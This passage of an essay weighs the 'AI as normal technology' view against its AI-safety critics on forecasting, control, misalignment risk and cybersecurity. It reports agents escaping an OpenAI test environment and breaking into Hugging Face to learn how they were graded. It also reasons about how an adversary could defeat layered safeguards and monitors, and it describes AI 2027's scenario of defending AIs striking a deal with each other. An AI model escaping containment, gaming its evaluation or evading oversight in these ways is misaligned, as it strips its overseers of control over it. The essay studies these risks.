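The parody defeats the argument from definition, since a quality can be hard to measure and still differ enormously between two things, but not the argument about power. A brilliant system with no access to money, machines or people can change very little, and people decide how much access to give it. Calling superintelligence incoherent doesn't settle whether they could keep control of that access, which is a question about safety.

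Kapoor and Narayanan argue that human ability depends more on tools and learning than on biology. Someone from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, though human brains have changed little since then. They see AI as another tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. In his July talk, Narayanan described a race between humans using AI and AI acting alone, and said that people could make sure the humans win.

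This risks being true by definition, much as in the parody, where a person standing on a train is larger than the train. If "human plus AI" counts as one unit, it can never do worse than the AI, because the human can always copy the AI's answer. But that may mean little. In chess, a grandmaster with a modern engine can match the engine by playing its moves but can seldom improve on them, so the pair is superhuman even though the human adds almost nothing to its strength.

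A fairer test is whether the person adds anything to what AI can do alone. In chess, people mostly don't, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI has far surpassed them there, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. Narayanan's claim about the race is therefore testable, provided that he compares people using AI with AI alone and doesn't credit the people with everything their tools do. Speed also matters, since a human who must approve every decision may lose to a system that doesn't wait for approval. Narayanan replies that society should refuse to let AI act alone in ways that threaten human control, but that would depend on people enforcing a policy rather than on human ability.

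### Forecasting and persuasion

The essay names two tasks that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to be unlike chess: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either task, especially teams with simple automated tools. They think human performance at both is already close to the "irreducible error", the error that no amount of skill can remove.

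For forecasting, one can state this exactly. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability p given the available information, and someone forecasts q, the expected score is:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster's expected error score is the sum of the irreducible error and the error from the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A team that forecasts 60% expects 0.22, so the best possible rival could improve on it by only 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that good teams are already roughly this close to the best possible score.

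Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but he objects to placing the limit at the best current human performance. Philip Tetlock's research identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's judgments. A limit declared before either advance would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed number, since better polling lowers the irreducible error and AI itself may improve human forecasters. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, benefits little from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

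The remaining, narrower disagreement is about the first term, irreducible error. The probability p depends on what a forecaster knows, so an AI that could find useful signals in millions of documents would have a lower irreducible error than a team that couldn't read them. Kapoor and Narayanan must hold that few such signals exist, or that simple tools can find them.

Their reply also makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the same AI as its rival, it can hardly lose by much, for the same reason as in chess. The original wording, "simple automated tools", is better because it allows a contest between an AI working alone and a team without a frontier model. But neither prediction has a deadline or a threshold for a meaningful lead, so one victory for AI would probably not settle the matter.

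Persuasion is even harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. They can ask participants to risk small sums, but this may reveal little about fraud or abuse. The prediction also omits scale, which may matter most. An AI only as persuasive as a skilled con artist wouldn't outperform trained humans, but it could do great damage by holding millions of conversations at once.

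### Discovering new science

In the joint statement, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before then, although the AI 2027 authors' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Hall and Myers (2026) wrote in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that by November 2026 AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate.

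How far this contradicts the forecast depends on what "independently" means. An AI that solves an open problem alone meets the standard if the word means finding the decisive argument without a person's guidance, but not if it also means choosing the question, because mathematicians had already posed the problem. One could also argue that the forecast was about science and that mathematics is a special case, since a computer can check a proof but not the importance of a new theory in biology. That fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where machines can verify the answer. He said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow domains such as the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

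Both camps made the forecast, so its failure would mean that capabilities had advanced faster than either expected, not that one of them was right. That would favour the critics on the speed of progress but wouldn't change the argument about external bottlenecks. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but still mostly failed to come up with better questions.

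## Does the view take misuse and misalignment too lightly?

Faster capability progress matters most for safety, because safeguards that contain today's agents may not contain next year's. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can cope with both misuse and misalignment by controlling how AI is used, without first making the models trustworthy.

### Control without alignment

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving up a password. A model asked to draft a bank's message to its customers can't easily tell whether the person asking works for the bank. Access to that person's files and messages would help, but it would break the basic security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Kapoor and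 Narayanan would rather defend where the attack arrives, with filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for users. These defences work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Kapoor and Narayanan also see many ways to control misalignment between locking a system away and having a person approve its every action, such as audits before deployment and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. They expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail early. Alexander was unconvinced, because the chatbot Grok had just declared itself "MechaHitler" on one of the world's most influential websites after its developer told it to avoid political correctness.

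Alexander's main objection, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, is that ordinary cybersecurity relies on conditions that would not hold against a hostile superintelligence. Defenders must know who is on their side, attackers must spend less than a state would, and the law must still be there after the attack. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will protect you from everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and nothing will protect you from Mossad. Intelligence agencies can't rely on these conditions either, so they also check that their own agents aren't working for the enemy, which is the equivalent of alignment. Alexander still wants control in the early stages, to allow time to develop something better.

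The two sides rely on different assumptions about how an agent would try to get past safeguards. Suppose an agent must get past three safeguards, each of which misses one attempt in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Over a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the first attempt almost certainly sets off an alarm, so a developer who responds at once prevents the other 999. Control can therefore work with mediocre safeguards. Alexander's adversary, however, would understand the safeguards, look for one approach that defeats all of them, and avoid the clumsy attempts that would expose it.

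Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 claim that control without alignment doesn't seem "particularly hard" is compatible with the joint statement they signed two months later. In that statement, Lifland and colleagues agreed that alignment is unsolved. They wrote that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is, which is a case for control. But the signatories also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. That weakens auditing, because auditors can't rule out misalignment they can't detect, so control must rely more on monitoring and restricted access.

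Better alignment doesn't necessarily reduce the need for control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

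### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its guardrails switched off (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Without being told to, agents running on the model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when agents in a separate evaluation got into its own systems and set off an alarm.

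Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for the break-in. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its models are. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats the break-in as evidence that alignment is falling behind capabilities, but adds that a company can be responsible for models it doesn't fully control.

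Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the two in September. They wrote that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but that control "is not a solved problem" and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They want research on better methods, usable tools based on existing ones, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They still think an extra dollar does more good in control than in alignment, but their view is much more guarded than it was a year earlier.

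The break-in is weak evidence about whether control would work against a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents as far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces. Even Alexander expects control to work in easier cases like this one, and it went wrong because OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. Two months before the break-in, *AI is not normal technology* had given a reason to doubt that companies would take them: laboratories that are racing each other have an incentive to tolerate errors, even if they care about safety.

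Kapoor and Narayanan also find some reassurance in the incident, because the public learned of the agents' behaviour and reacted fiercely while the harm was still small. That is an advantage of gradual progress. But the public can't react to a failure that nobody notices, and OpenAI took about a week to notice this one.

It is also unclear how well the known methods work. OpenAI plans to have AI models monitor the reasoning its agents write out as they work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that AI-written analysis of the incident was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI monitors may still be useful, because flagging one suspicious step is easier than reconstructing what hundreds of agents did, but they are not yet good enough for a company to leave them unsupervised.

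### Is catastrophic misalignment speculative?

Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already settled, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved the question.
2. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how the future will unfold, and further observation won't remove much of it.
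3. Catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid. The argument for it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research could show to be false, so the true risk may be zero.
4. Nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate the risk. Published probabilities are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

They conclude that policymakers should not weigh costs and benefits using these probabilities, and should make it a priority to reduce the uncertainty.

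Alexander replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgments. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Elsewhere, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Someone who knew the whole future would put any such risk at 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them.

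This is a good objection to the premise about probabilities, since nuclear forecasts have no firm foundation either and governments still plan for nuclear war. It is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, because nobody doubts that nuclear war is possible, while some informed people doubt that AI could escape all human control.

The comparison with the asteroid is weaker. *AI is not normal technology* objects that no single measurement could settle the risk from AI, because it depends on billions of decisions about deployment, on deliberate misuse, and on behaviour that nobody designed. The risk seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty:

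risk of catastrophe = chance that the assumptions are true × chance of catastrophe if they are

If the assumptions have a 50% chance of being true, and people would then have a 10% chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is 5%. Research might reduce the 50% to zero, but that possibility is no reason to act as if it were zero now. Astronomers ruled out the impact years before it could have happened, and nobody knows whether alignment researchers will have an answer that early.

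*AI is not normal technology* goes further and argues that the impact would be large enough to outweigh a low probability. Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about probability estimates are most useful against this argument, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any policy if the probability is a guess. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the probability.

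Alexander uses COVID-19 to illustrate the danger of waiting. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's spread, with "base-raters", who thought the worst scenarios unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right. Alexander admits that other scares came to nothing, and asks only that people use their best judgment instead of treating great uncertainty as proof of safety. COVID-19 supports that request, but it can't show how much weight AI risk deserves, because the world had been through pandemics before.

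He also argues that the essay's own concerns fail its test. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to take the erosion of social trust seriously, but nobody has a precise model of that either, and AI might even improve trust. They could answer that some social harms, such as discrimination, are already visible, or that the remedies cost less. Those would be reasonable grounds for treating the risks differently, but they don't determine whether a risk is speculative.

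Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point and did not address these objections in their guide, but their later writing on cyberattacks is closer to what Alexander asked for. In September 2026, they wrote that they couldn't be certain AI agents would make widespread attacks possible, but that there was enough evidence to justify urgent action.

### Spreading defences or restricting access

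In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful models would give those companies power over everyone else and make society depend on a single point of failure. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but still required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. In their reply to Thompson, also published by the Institute, they argue that AI has no such bottleneck. One technical breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

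Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They accept that testing models before release can give defenders time, and they regard American export controls on chips as modest. They ask for stronger justification when a government acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses the normal legislative process. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

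Alexander considers part of this a straw man. He writes that almost nobody in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. Most proposals would restrict those companies or create treaties between states, which would reduce the concentration of power. He also doubts that wider access helps a government respond to surprises. A government that needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

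His more fundamental objection is that attackers and defenders might both be using misaligned AI. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on AI systems to defend against the other, and the systems make a deal with each other. Defence might still work if only some systems were misaligned, but he worries that none would be aligned without a concerted effort. Misalignment would not affect a hospital's paper records or a power station's manual controls. But the more defenders hand over to AI, the more their resilience depends on alignment, which Kapoor and Narayanan had hoped not to need.

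Alexander also accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of neglecting distant risks. He argues that even if a crisis is 50 years away, people will wish they had prepared earlier, as they now do with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The charge is unfair when applied to misuse, because Kapoor and Narayanan have asked for more investment and said that the transition won't be smooth by default. It is fairer when applied to superintelligence, because they see no need to plan for what might come after the world they describe.

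#### Biological weapons

*AI is not normal technology* presents engineered pathogens as the most concrete catastrophic risk. AI wouldn't have to act on its own, only make it easier for someone to design and produce a pathogen. Even if companies kept the best models away from most criminals, states would still have them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson addresses the same issue. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, but they work only if they stop the attack. A company can distribute a software fix within hours, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, and a contagious pathogen spreads in the meantime. A few months' delay in access could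 therefore help most in biology, if governments used it to improve their defences.

### Mythos and the fuzzers

Software gives a better test of whether defenders benefit from wide access. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners under Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that some security experts were sceptical of Anthropic's account.

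Kapoor argued that month that Mythos resembled fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. He and Narayanan developed the comparison in their reply to Thompson. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, but they mostly helped defenders, who had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that new kinds of attack had briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, such as when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that AI might do so again.

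The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a fuzzer finds a flaw, but someone still has to turn it into a working attack, and AI can now do some of that work. ExploitGym, a benchmark Willison describes, tests whether agents can do this for 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120, while most of the other systems managed fewer than 15. Second, finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Some of that backlog was inevitable so soon after discovery, but it shows that AI can find flaws much faster than defenders fix them.

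Security specialists expected the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. SANS, a security training organisation, predicted that attacks would surge over the next 6 to 12 months, as criminals hurried to use secret flaws before defenders fixed them, and that basic software security would then improve to an unprecedented degree. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects attackers to concentrate on old software that nobody can reliably patch. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list hospitals, schools and power grids among poorly defended targets, so the defenders' long-run advantage may come too late for some of them.

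The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. The government had required developers of the leading American models to limit what the models could do in cybersecurity, so Hugging Face couldn't use them to defend itself and turned to Chinese open models instead. Willison considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument well. But the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model inside a leading laboratory, which is where Alexander expected danger to appear first. Open models also carry risks. Platformer notes that a company can suspend an attacker's account on a closed model but can't recall an open one, so a freely available model as capable as Mythos might help hackers more than defenders.

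By September, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they acknowledged that they had underestimated how quickly cybersecurity capabilities could improve. The fuzzing comparison was a poor guide to how urgent the next few months would be, though it may still prove right in the long run.

### What both camps would do

Despite these disputes, the two camps want many of the same policies. In the joint statement, they agreed that:

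- developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during and after training;
- governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers, give independent safety researchers legal safe harbours, and build up their own technical expertise;
- nobody should let current AI systems autonomously control critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.

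Alexander described Kapoor and Narayanan as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". But this agreement has not been enough to get policies on transparency, auditing or safe harbours adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of them.

Alexander still disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about what to do when safety conflicts with other goals. He would weigh each such choice knowing that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced, while they want a high bar for restrictions based on harms that nobody has yet seen. Kapoor and Narayanan would slow reckless companies mainly through standards for how companies are run, though Narayanan has separately supported regulating closed loops of AI self-improvement. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment for strong AGI as essential, and leaves open eventually letting an AI system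 make important decisions if someone could rigorously show that it was aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep making those decisions and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.
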